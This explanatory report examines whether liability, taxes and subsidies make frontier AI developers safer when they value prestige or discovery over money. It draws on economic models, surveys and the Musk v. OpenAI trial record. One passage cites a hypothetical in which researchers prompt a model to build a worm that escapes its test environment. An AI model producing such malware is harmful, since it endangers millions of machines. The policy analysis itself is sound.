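# Do liability, taxes and subsidies make AI developers safer if they want prestige and discovery more than money?

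## What do incentive-based safety policies assume about the people who build AI?

Incentive-based safety policies try to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer by changing what its developers stand to gain or lose. A government can make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, tax risky development, or subsidize safety work. These monetary levers work through a developer's income and costs. They mainly target frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models of their time. The theory behind the levers comes from economics, which usually assumes that a business wants profit. People who build AI may also want to be first, to be admired, and to find out whether something can be done. How well the levers work on such people depends on what part money plays in those goals.

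### Why a developer may take too much risk

A company that releases a model early keeps most of the gain from speed: customers, revenue, and first pick of scarce chips and researchers. If a criminal then uses the model to write a computer worm, the owners of the infected machines bear most of the loss. Economists call such a cost to outsiders a negative externality. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) considers this the core policy problem of frontier AI, because developers do not bear the risks they create by training and deploying these systems.

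Markets correct part of the problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that buyers pay less for products they know are unsafe, and that accidents damage a company's reputation. But few buyers can judge the safety of a complex model, and the person harmed may not be a buyer, just as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that those that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals.

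None of this requires recklessness. A careful manager who counts only the company's own costs will still spend too little on safety.

### One firm, three policies

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates the problem with numbers that fit an AI company as well as a blasting crew. Suppose a firm is about to release a model that might cause an accident costing other people $100 million. The firm can do no safety work, a moderate amount, or a lot. The cost of the work includes the revenue the firm loses by releasing later. Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. The last three columns show what the firm itself expects to pay. All sums are in millions of dollars.

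| Safety work | Cost of the work | Chance of accident | Expected harm to others | Firm's cost, no policy | Firm's cost, strict liability or Pigouvian tax | Firm's cost, subsidy of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 | −1 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 |

A moderate amount of safety work is best for society as a whole. Moving from none to moderate costs 3 and prevents 5 in expected harm, while moving from moderate to high costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more. Without any policy, the firm does no safety work because it would spend money without saving any.

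**Liability** is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, enforced by a court afterward. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident it causes. Its expected cost becomes 15 with no safety work, 13 with moderate work and 14 with high, so it chooses moderate. Under the more common negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires moderate work, the firm's cost is 15 for none, 3 for moderate and 6 for high, so it again chooses moderate. Negligence is harder for the court to apply because it has to decide how much care was proper.

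**A Pigouvian tax** equals the harm that an activity imposes on others. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that market prices leave out costs such as damage from factory smoke. Here the firm would pay 15, 10 or 8 in advance, depending on its safety work, and would again choose "moderate". Shavell's dictionary entry *liability for accidents* (2008) notes that the main difference from liability is that a tax is based on expected harm rather than actual harm, so it can work even on a firm too poor to pay for the accident. The tax must vary with the firm's level of care. Under a flat tax of 10, the firm's total cost would be 10 with no safety work and 13 with moderate safety work, so it would still choose "none", and the tax could only affect whether it releases the model.

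Such taxes also require someone to estimate the harm in advance, which Faivre and Cen (2026) list among the standard objections in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Weil prefers liability for this reason. Economists can roughly estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but it is much harder to predict how much a particular decision in an AI laboratory would contribute to a future disaster.

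**A safety subsidy** is a public payment for safety work. In the example, the state has to offer more than 3, since the firm gains nothing else from moderate work. If the state pays 4 for at least moderate work, the firm gains 1 and accepts. Real firms may need less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that can charge more for a safer AI model, because the businesses that build products on it bear costs when it proves unsafe. Under the paper's assumptions, fines raise safety spending but cut profits, while subsidies raise both at the public's expense. Weil would instead use subsidies and prizes to pay for safety research that every company can use but none has enough reason to fund alone.

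All three policies assume that the person who decides will trade safety against money. Under liability, moderate safety work is only $2 million cheaper than none. Suppose it also causes a month's delay, and the director would give up $7 million to avoid seeing a rival announce first. Moderate work then costs the director the equivalent of $20 million, against $15 million for none, so the director chooses to do none.

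This is consistent with the economics, since Shavell says that a person's utility, the economist's measure of how well off someone is, can depend on anything the person cares about. But it changes the right size of the levy. The $3 million spent on safety work uses up real resources, but if the director gives up first place, the rival gets it, so most of the director's private loss is not a loss to society. A tax or damages award would have to exceed twice the harm to bring this director back to moderate work. To set it, the authority would need to know how much the director minds losing, which does not appear in any company's accounts.

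### Prestige and curiosity

*What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization* (Lam, 2010) distinguishes between "gold" (money), "ribbon" (reputation and career) and "puzzle" (satisfaction in the work itself). Ribbon and puzzle correspond roughly to prestige and curiosity.

**Prestige** is esteem from others for an achievement. It depends on rank, and a developer mostly loses it if someone else gets there first. The loss isn't total, since Stein (2021) found that structural biologists who lost a race to publish received only 20 percent fewer citations. **Curiosity** is the wish to find something out or make it work. Doing the work satisfies it, whatever the worker's rank and whether or not anyone sells the result.

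Races for money and races for rank call for different policies. One remedy for a dangerous race is an agreement to divide the winnings, which Askell and colleagues mention as a way to make racing less tempting. Money is easy to divide, but rank is not. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) models buyers who care about their position relative to others, and in that model status is zero-sum among the participants. Rivals can share credit if they join one team beforehand, but a winner cannot share being first with the loser afterwards.

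Better information may not help much either. Askell and colleagues count "an unwarranted focus on relative gains and losses" among the misconceptions that make companies less willing to cooperate. But for someone who wants prestige, this focus isn't a misconception, because relative gains are what they want.

Curious researchers are easier to accommodate, because they can study a model that the company never releases, repeat a result that a rival got first, or move to an equally absorbing problem in safety. A delayed release matters little to them. But their curiosity can still cause harm. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine researchers who test a new model by prompting it to create a sophisticated worm, which then escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. A tax on sales would do nothing to prevent that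 experiment, so a policy aimed at curious people has to cover what happens inside the laboratory.

Other motives, such as the desire for power, also make people hurry and are easy to mistake for a desire for prestige. Power here means control over what other people can do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists a drive for dominance among the pressures behind risky development, alongside profit and national security. A secret lead is much more valuable to someone who wants power than to someone who wants prestige. Public honours for restraint might therefore tempt a developer who wants prestige, but they would not give a developer who wants power the control they seek.

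Another motive is the belief that one's own laboratory is the safest. A developer who thinks that rivals take worse precautions concludes that disaster is more likely unless they build the technology first, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls "benevolent preemption". Someone who doesn't care about fame can reason this way. Because the belief is about facts, evidence might in principle change it. In practice the motives mix, because people are good at finding reasons why what they want to do is also right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points to such motivated reasoning among developers.

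Overconfidence weakens liability even when the developer cares only about money. If the managers of the firm in the table put each accident risk at a tenth of the true figure, they expect to pay damages of 1.5, 1 or 0.8. With the cost of safety work added, their expected totals are 1.5, 4 and 6.8, so they do no safety work. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to press ahead may be the ones that most underestimate their own risks. A Pigouvian tax has an advantage here if the authority's risk estimate is sound, because the firm pays according to that estimate and not its own.

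### Three ways money still matters

People who value prestige or curiosity more than wealth still care about money, and it can affect their behavior in three ways.

A financial penalty could still influence a developer who cares more about prestige or discovery, most simply because that developer may also want money. Lam surveyed 735 scientists at five British research universities and interviewed 36. Far fewer of them cared about personal gain than about reputation, but some did. The penalty would have to be large enough to matter to the person making the decision, which may be difficult if that person is already rich.

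Developers who mainly want prestige and discovery still need money to pursue them. Many of the scientists Lam studied took on commercial work to pay for research that would earn them recognition. Frontier AI needs costly computing power and skilled staff, so a developer with no interest in luxury may still care intensely about the budget. Unless a patron is willing to bear losses, a developer's expected income has to cover its spending, whatever its director wants. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would use this constraint directly. A developer could not deploy its system unless it persuaded an insurer to write an affordable policy or investors to put up enough capital. The policy would have less effect if a wealthy patron covered the expense, or if the charge were too small to take any chips or researchers away from the project.

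The last way money can influence developers is by signalling other people's disapproval. A court judgment is public, and a developer who wants esteem may mind the finding of fault more than the payment. A small fine could then work as well as a large one, if the right people hear about it. But a payment can also fail to signal disapproval. Faivre and Cen discuss the objection that a tax puts a price on harmful conduct without forbidding it, so firms may treat it as a fee and carry on. Other people may not see a company that has paid the fee as a wrongdoer. Attaching a payment to careful conduct can even weaken the wish to be careful, which economists and psychologists call crowding out.

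Money is in any case only part of what a policymaker has to work with. Askell and colleagues sort incentives for responsible development into four kinds:

- social incentives, such as praise or criticism for particular conduct;
- economic incentives, which governments, philanthropists, industry or consumers can create;
- legal incentives, which forbid certain kinds of development on pain of fines or worse;
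- incentives specific to AI, such as early access to the newest computing power.

Legal, economic and social incentives overlap. A fine is a legal penalty that costs money, and it becomes a social penalty too once newspapers report it. Early access to chips appeals directly to a developer who wants to be first, without anyone having to put a dollar value on that wish.

### Two starting points

*Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, Nottingham's blog post about a conversation with a law student, describes two views of how far policy should treat AI companies as profit-seeking firms. On one view, they are ordinary businesses. The law should make them pay for the harm they cause, the state should openly subsidise innovation where it wants more of it, and a company that cannot afford its liabilities should not be in business. On the other view, they are closer to public-interest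 bodies. They give society more value than they collect in revenue, so heavy liability would charge them for the harm they do without paying them for the good.

The business view has considerable merit. It makes both the liability and the subsidy visible, whereas lenient rules would hide a subsidy for risk, and it stops a company from citing its mission to avoid paying what it owes. A reader who replied to the post added that public benefit corporations, which must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose, still need vast sums for computing and so have a strong reason to keep investors happy. Nottingham's doubt is about individual researchers. By the post's estimate, fewer than a hundred research leads have the skill to build superintelligence, and many of them will not simply go to the highest bidder. That number is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a few people whom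 money motivates only weakly have considerable influence over what gets built.

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI at the time, found it implausible that companies care only about profit, but mostly assumed it anyway as a kind of worst case. They thought other motives, such as wanting to benefit people, would generally favour responsible development and "rarely push against it". They also warned that treating companies as driven by profit can help make them so.

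The worst-case argument holds for benevolence but is much weaker for prestige. Like the director in the example, a developer who wants to be first has a reason to cut safety work that a pure profit-seeker lacks. The public-interest view has the same gap, because a developer who is not motivated by money may still be careless. The lack of a profit motive is therefore not by itself a reason for lighter liability. Whatever the company's motives, one argument for liability is that the victims or the public will pay for an accident if the company does not. Its motives do matter to the separate claim that the prospect of paying will make its people more careful.

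## What do AI developers want, and who inside a company decides?

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that the owners of AI companies want short-term profits, while researchers want to solve whatever problem makes them curious, such as how to make a computer recognize things in images. He added that researchers don't usually start from a view about the future of humanity (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). If Hinton is right, liability and taxes should influence owners but have little effect on researchers.

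Hinton sold a startup to Google in 2013 and worked there for ten years, so he knows both groups firsthand. But his account leaves out prestige, as well as the founders and executives who choose what to build and when to release it. The evidence on these people is uneven. Economists have payroll data on researchers, and a lawsuit has exposed the private letters of one company's founders, but we have to infer what investors want mostly from what they paid for.

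### Researchers: pay, credit and computing power

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. In 2001 the best-paid 1 percent in industry earned about $595,000 a year, compared with $301,000 for the best-paid 1 percent in universities. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, in constant dollars and excluding unexercised stock options. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

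Akcigit and colleagues then compared academics who moved to a company with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Three years later, those who had joined companies earned 63 percent more than those who had stayed in academia, and their output of papers had fallen by about 65 percent. Their patenting rose sharply, from a low base. These researchers seem to have given up scientific credit for money.

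Researchers who moved to industry may have had reasons other than pay. After 2017, young researchers increasingly joined large, established firms, which offered computing power as well as high salaries. Even at the end of the period, only about 3.4 percent of AI researchers in universities left for industry in a year, up from 2.2 percent, although some of those who stayed presumably had no offer.

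To measure how much a scientist values credit, we need to see the same person choose between a job that offers more of it and a job that pays more. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were finishing a job search, most of them after a postdoctoral post, and kept the 66 who had more than one research offer. They had 166 offers in total. Stern asked about each offer's salary and whether the employer would let the scientist publish.

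Comparing offers made to the same person matters because the most able scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. Stern found almost no relation between salary and permission to publish across different people, but among offers to the same person, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less, on salaries that averaged a little over $60,000. The gap remained after Stern allowed for bonuses, stock options and chances of promotion, so scientists who took these jobs don't seem to be simply accepting lower pay now in return for higher pay later.

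The estimate is fragile because more than nine in ten of the offers allowed publishing, leaving only a dozen or so that didn't for comparison. It also became smaller and only marginally significant when Stern left out university jobs. It is better evidence of a desire for prestige than of curiosity. Jobs that let people continue their own research projects also paid less, but this was partly because of differences between kinds of employer.

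If jobs with publishing pay a quarter less, as Stern's figure suggests, a scientist who earns 100 in such a job should be equally happy with about 133 in a job without it. The AI researchers who left for industry got 163 for every 100 earned by those who changed universities. The comparison is rough, because these researchers still published a little and work in a different field and decade. Still, scientists can care about credit and accept a job that offers less of it if the pay is high enough.

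When someone simply asks AI researchers what they want, money comes lower. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, emailed 2,325 recent PhD graduates of leading American programs between November 2019 and January 2020, and 254 replied, or 11 percent. Between 64 and 70 percent called each of four things extremely important in a job:

- room to grow;
- good colleagues and professional culture;
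- freedom to pursue their research interests;
- interesting technical challenges.

About half said the same of salary. Salary did better when they were asked about a choice they had actually made. Asked to pick up to five considerations that had decided where they went after the PhD, 41 percent of US citizens and 61 percent of foreign graduates working in the United States picked salary and benefits. Just over half of all respondents worked in universities, so the sample leans toward people who had not taken industry salaries.

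Pay mattered more in a later survey of a broader group. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, surveyed 750 American AI professionals in late 2024. IT Brew (2025) reported that 68 percent rated a competitive salary very important, and 70 percent said the same of job security. According to G42, only 43 percent were very satisfied with their pay. But the respondents were AI workers of all kinds, few of whom are likely to make decisions at a frontier laboratory, and G42 was writing advice on how to hire them.

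By 2026 the most sought-after researchers could get rich almost anywhere in the industry, and they kept changing employers. In June Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* found that some wanted equity before a share offering, but that top researchers also cared about computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A recruiter attributed the moves partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world."

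Computing power had ranked near the bottom in the survey by Aiken and colleagues. If its rise is real, researchers' curiosity has become expensive to satisfy. Someone who wants to know how a very large model behaves needs an employer with a very large budget.

### Founders: money, control and rivalry

The fullest record of what founders want comes from Musk v. OpenAI, tried in federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission and that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI answered that Musk had wanted control, failed to get it, and was now trying to slow a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

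The most damaging document about money was Brockman's private journal, where he wrote in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted that entry when she sent the case to trial (Fortune, 2026). By the time Brockman testified, his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026), and he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). He told the court that pay was "secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

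A joint letter from the same month may be better evidence than either. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and later OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote it while negotiating with Musk and Altman over a for-profit company. They admitted that they had not objected to the terms on control because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They called this attitude wrong and offered to give up their equity. OpenAI (2024) published the letter to support its own side of the dispute, but the admission reflects badly on Brockman and Sutskever, which is a reason to believe it.

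They were worried about Musk having control. He wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the equity, and Altman testified that Musk had first asked for 90, CTV News reported. Musk also wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company," adding that this would change quickly. By OpenAI's account, he said he didn't care about equity for its own sake but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says he also surprised the others by talking about his children controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities. Altman also testified that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

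Brockman and Sutskever turned Musk down, replying that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship." The refusal put their largest source of money at risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, according to what OpenAI's lawyer told the jury, Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped in the middle of the talks. OpenAI says it later offered Musk equity several times and that he declined. These choices are better evidence of what each side wanted than their statements are, because each side accepted a loss of money in a dispute about power.

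The founders' rivalry with Google is harder to classify. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, expresses a belief about who can be trusted rather than a wish for admiration. But other passages do look like a wish for status. In November 2017 Musk doubted that the others could raise the money they needed, and Brockman wrote in his journal that if they did, they would have shown Musk they could beat him at something he was great at. A few months later Musk warned that he would publicly distance himself from OpenAI if people's perception of his influence didn't match the reality.

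Altman's case is unusual because he has said publicly that he owns no stake in OpenAI (Quartz, 2026). Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman does have a stake, so he still has some financial interest. But if his statement is accurate, the person running OpenAI has no direct share in its value, and its rapid growth needs some further explanation.

On May 18 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had run out. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The court therefore did not rule on whether the founders' promises had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk said he would appeal, according to Axios' *In Musk v.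 Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*.

Readers therefore have to interpret the documents without a court's findings, and lawyers chose which ones became famous. Musk's lawyers looked for lines about money, while OpenAI's looked for lines about control. The balance between the two motives in the public record may reflect the lawyers' tactics more than the founders' priorities. The record does establish that the same people had both motives, often in the same week.

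### Companies: the need for capital

A frontier laboratory is very expensive to run, whatever its founders want. OpenAI's founders learned this over 2017 and 2018. In July 2017 Sutskever asked for a cluster of 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and another $5–6 million to run. By November Brockman had written in his journal that they would need up to $150 million for 2018, and the founders were talking about $10 billion in the long run. In December 2018 Musk told them that several hundred million would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

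Donors gave far less than that. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to its own figures in Fortune (2024). Together, that is roughly what Brockman thought it might need for a single year. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and Microsoft began to invest. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI wanted giant data centers full of expensive computers, according to AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report.

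Labor is also a large expense. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) estimated that it makes up 29–49 percent of total costs at laboratories training frontier models. So even a director with no interest in money has to care about it if the researchers do. OpenAI's founders wanted a for-profit company both to raise capital and to attract top talent, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

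This break-even constraint is loose, because investors will cover years of losses if they expect enough income afterward. When the trial ended, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and had not yet made a profit. Investors may also have reasons besides income. Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research, and most people at Microsoft doubted OpenAI's claims when the company first invested. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained in a 2022 email that it would lose $4 billion on OpenAI the next year, and wrote that spending such sums without having "control of destiny" made no sense. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a report on the trial, quotes the email, as well as messages from early 2023 in which Nadella urged Altman to start charging for ChatGPT soon.

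AI companies can also raise capital on the stock market. At the time of the trial, OpenAI and other AI companies were moving toward historically large share offerings, AM 870 The Answer reported. Managers of a listed company face a share price that outsiders can push down on any trading day, and a low price makes it more expensive to raise more money or reward staff with stock. But a listing can also bring in enough capital for a company to afford decisions that earn nothing for a while.

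### Who can overrule the investors

Some founders keep control after selling most of the company. Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long controlled Google's parent Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders can sell, which lowers the share price, but they can't outvote a founder who prefers faster research to a larger dividend. Musk asked for similar control of OpenAI in 2017.

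A wealthy patron can give a developer more to spend, which weakens the effect of any tax on its budget. When Musk stopped paying during the dispute over control, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operating costs, according to OpenAI. But the same episode shows that patronage is an unsteady basis for independence, since Musk had used his money as a bargaining tool. Few patrons can give on the necessary scale. According to Brockman's notes, Musk told him that donors who saw the figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills."

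Governments are an exception, because a state can accept losses that no investor would for the sake of military strength or national standing. If it also pays a laboratory's fines, they only move public money from one government account to another. In July 2017 Brockman sent Musk a plan whose third stage, after a nonprofit and a for-profit company, was a "government project," with question marks in place of a date.

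OpenAI's staff had more power than the board that employed them. In November 2023 the company's nonprofit board, which had no duty to enrich investors, dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, a former board member, later testified that the reasons included his resistance to the board's oversight and doubts about his honesty. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever had helped to remove Altman but also signed the letter. He did so to keep the company from being destroyed, according to his testimony in Fortune (2026).

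It isn't clear what the employees wanted. Many had a financial interest in OpenAI's future, which the crisis threatened, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or afraid of losing work they cared about. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had the money and chips to let them continue that work elsewhere, so their power over the board came partly from Microsoft's willingness to spend.

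Who decides therefore depends on the decision. Researchers choose which experiments to run day to day, and may be the only people who know how risky those experiments are. Executives set the release date and the size of the safety team. Investors have the most say over whether to build another data center. A financial penalty on the company affects investors directly and executives through them, but may never affect researchers unless a manager changes their instructions.

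### How far to trust the evidence

People tend to describe their motives in ways that make them look good. Brockman called pay secondary while an opposing lawyer was asking why he had not given most of a $30 billion stake to charity, and he could hardly have said anything else. Job surveys have the same problem to a lesser degree, because "interesting technical challenges" sounds better than "salary." Private journals and letters are better evidence, although their writers also like to think well of themselves.

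Observers make the opposite mistake. In a 1999 study, the psychologist Chip Heath asked MBA students to rank eight possible motives of customer service representatives at Citibank. The students put pay first and learning new things last. The representatives put developing their skills first, learning new things third and pay seventh. Heath argued that people give more weight to outside rewards such as money when they judge others than when they judge themselves, which he called the extrinsic incentives bias. Someone who reads one line of Brockman's journal and concludes that he only wanted a billion dollars may be making this error. But the representatives were describing themselves, so the gap could come from their vanity as well as the students' cynicism, which is a reason to distrust both rankings.

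Surveys also can't establish why researchers want very high pay. A researcher choosing between $10 million and $20 million a year may want the extra money for what it buys, or because it shows who the better researcher is. In July 2026 Axios reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about new recruits joining for the money and not the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other laboratory, and that when all of them pay millions, nobody can really test a recruit's conviction. The motive matters for policy because a tax that takes the same share from everyone reduces what researchers can buy but doesn't change how they rank by pay.

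### The case that the premise is largely false

A skeptic can argue that AI developers respond to money much as other businesspeople do, whatever they say about prestige and discovery. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp" (compensation). OpenAI could already offer famous colleagues, an inspiring mission and considerable freedom, but these people left for better pay. The data from Akcigit and colleagues fit the same pattern on a much larger scale. OpenAI's founders were planning a company within two years of starting it as a charity, and one of them eventually held a stake worth almost $30 billion.

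The skeptic's argument doesn't require founders to be greedy. Investors fund the laboratories they expect a return from, and a laboratory without capital soon falls behind the frontier. OpenAI's leaders considered remaining a pure nonprofit and concluded that they would fall behind. If competition keeps removing laboratories that neglect income, the remaining ones will act like profit-seekers whatever their leaders' motives, and policymakers can ignore those motives.

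Companies may seek prestige because it helps their business. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that key talent around the world would take notice. Being first brings recruits, customers and investors. A company that cared only about profit would therefore also try to be first, so much of the apparent evidence that developers want prestige would fit a desire for money equally well.

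This argument refutes the idea that frontier developers are indifferent to money, but it does less to weaken the claim that many of those in charge want something else more. When money conflicted with other goals in November 2017, Brockman ranked the options in his journal. He and Sutskever preferred even the nonprofit to joining Tesla, Musk's car company, which could have offered them a billion-dollar budget and valuable shares. Musk would not keep paying for a laboratory that he didn't control. These are a few choices by a few people, in extracts that one litigant selected, but choices between money and another goal can show which one people want more.

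The argument from competition is also weaker than it seems, because competition for capital removes laboratories that can't raise money, not necessarily those that take too much risk with it. Investors who expect one company to win most of the market may prefer a founder obsessed with being first. The surviving laboratories could then be very good at raising money and still give up more for speed than a careful profit-seeker would.

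A founder like that would care about a penalty mainly because it left the project with fewer chips or researchers. The $100 million cost of the accident in Shavell's example is about 0.01% of OpenAI's valuation at the time of the trial.

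## Does a tax slow a developer who wants to win more than to earn?

A tax can leave a developer who cares more about winning than earning with fewer chips and researchers, but how many fewer depends on what the government taxes and who covers the developer's losses. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the race as a winner-take-all contest, in which every team pays for its research and only the winner collects the prize. The model is simple enough to work through by hand. Most of the incentives the paper describes are financial, but it also mentions an "essentially religious belief" in technology as the savior of humanity.

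### A race with one prize

Two teams each decide how much research to pay for. If one team invests *x* and its rival invests *y*, the first team's chance of winning is

*a* × *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

Here *a* is the best chance the team could have, however much it spent. *b* reflects how hard the problem is. A team with no rival gets half of its best chance when it invests *b*. Each unit of research costs *c*, and the prize is worth 1.

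Naudé and Dimitri first assume that a team wants the highest possible chance of winning and is limited only by the need to break even. More research always improves its chance, so it keeps investing until its expected winnings just cover its costs. If the rival stays out, that happens at *a*/*c* − *b*. A team that wants the most profit stops much earlier, at √(*ab*/*c*) − *b*, where another unit of research would cost more than it adds to expected winnings.

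Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 1. The team that wants profit invests 0.145, which gives it a 36 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of 0.21. The team that wants to win invests 0.5, more than three times as much, which gives it a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of zero.

The leading team's motive also affects who else takes part. If every team wants to win, only the team with the highest *a*/*c* − *b* invests, because it will spend so much that no weaker team could cover its own costs. Naudé and Dimitri find this mildly reassuring, since they believe that a race with fewer teams is less dangerous. But if the leader wants profit, weaker teams can invest too. For example, if a weaker rival with an *a*/*c* − *b* of 0.3 wants to win, it invests 0.167 and the leader only 0.133, so the less capable team does more of the research.

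### Taxing the prize

Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing whoever wins. The rate would depend on how "unfriendly" the winning AGI is, from zero for the safest system to 100 percent for the worst. The tax would apply to the whole prize, with no deduction for research costs.

A team that expects to pay a 50 percent tax acts as if the prize were worth half as much. The team that wants profit cuts its investment by about 50 percent, from 0.145 to 0.073, and the team that wants to win cuts its investment by 60 percent, from 0.5 to 0.2. The team that wants to win makes the larger percentage cut because it was already spending everything it expected to win, so any lost income comes out of its research budget. At tax rates above 83 percent, neither team would invest anything.

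That is the best case for taxing people who want to win, and it depends on the break-even constraint. Naudé and Dimitri don't consider patrons or prestige, so the calculations from here on are this report's extension of their model.

Suppose a patron will accept an expected loss of up to 1, the value of the prize. The team that wants to win then invests 1.56 without the tax and 1.28 with it. The tax cuts research by 18 percent, but the team's chance of winning stays at about 56 percent because the last units of research added very little. Even a 100 percent tax would leave the team with the patron's money to spend. Patient investors like OpenAI's can also cover a developer's losses.

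Prestige weakens the tax in a different way, because governments can't tax prestige. Suppose the director of the team that wanted profit also values being first at 3, three times as much as the money. Without a tax, the team invests 0.390. With a 50 percent tax on the money, it invests 0.358, a cut of only 8 percent, because the tax takes 0.5 from a total prize of 4. A 100 percent tax on the money would cut investment by 17 percent.

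### Taxing the inputs

A tax on computing power raises *c*, the cost of each unit of research. For a team that cares only about money, or one that wants to win but has to break even, doubling *c* has exactly the same effect on investment as taking half the prize, because investment depends on the ratio of the prize to *c*. The two taxes can therefore be compared fairly, and their effects differ only when a patron, prestige or curiosity also influences the decision.

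| What the developer wants | No tax | 50% tax on the prize | Doubled cost of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.145 | 0.073 (−49%) | 0.073 (−49%) |
| To win, but must break even | 0.500 | 0.200 (−60%) | 0.200 (−60%) |
| To win, with a patron who will lose up to 1 | 1.56 | 1.28 (−18%) | 0.77 (−51%) |
| Profit, plus prestige worth 3 | 0.390 | 0.358 (−8%) | 0.246 (−37%) |
| Profit, plus enjoyment of the research | 0.246 | 0.145 (−41%) | 0.100 (−59%) |

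A director who wants prestige is willing to pay more for each chip, but still has to pay for it. As the value of prestige grows, the effect of the prize tax on investment shrinks toward zero, while doubling the cost of inputs always cuts investment by at least 29 percent. In the example with prestige, the government can expect about 0.23 from the prize tax and 0.25 from the input tax, so the difference in effect isn't because the input tax is much heavier.

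The last row describes a curious developer, who gets 0.5 in enjoyment from each unit of research, whoever wins. Before any tax, that enjoyment offsets half the cost of the research. The input tax doubles the cost, so the enjoyment then offsets only a quarter of it. The tax therefore affects this developer even more than one who wants only profit.

In the row for prestige, a team under the prize tax invests 0.358 and expects to lose about 0.12 in money, which someone has to cover. If nobody will, the team has to break even, which limits its investment to 0.2 under either tax and makes the two taxes equally strong again. The choice between them therefore matters most for developers with patient investors or a wealthy parent company, who are also the most able to put prestige first.

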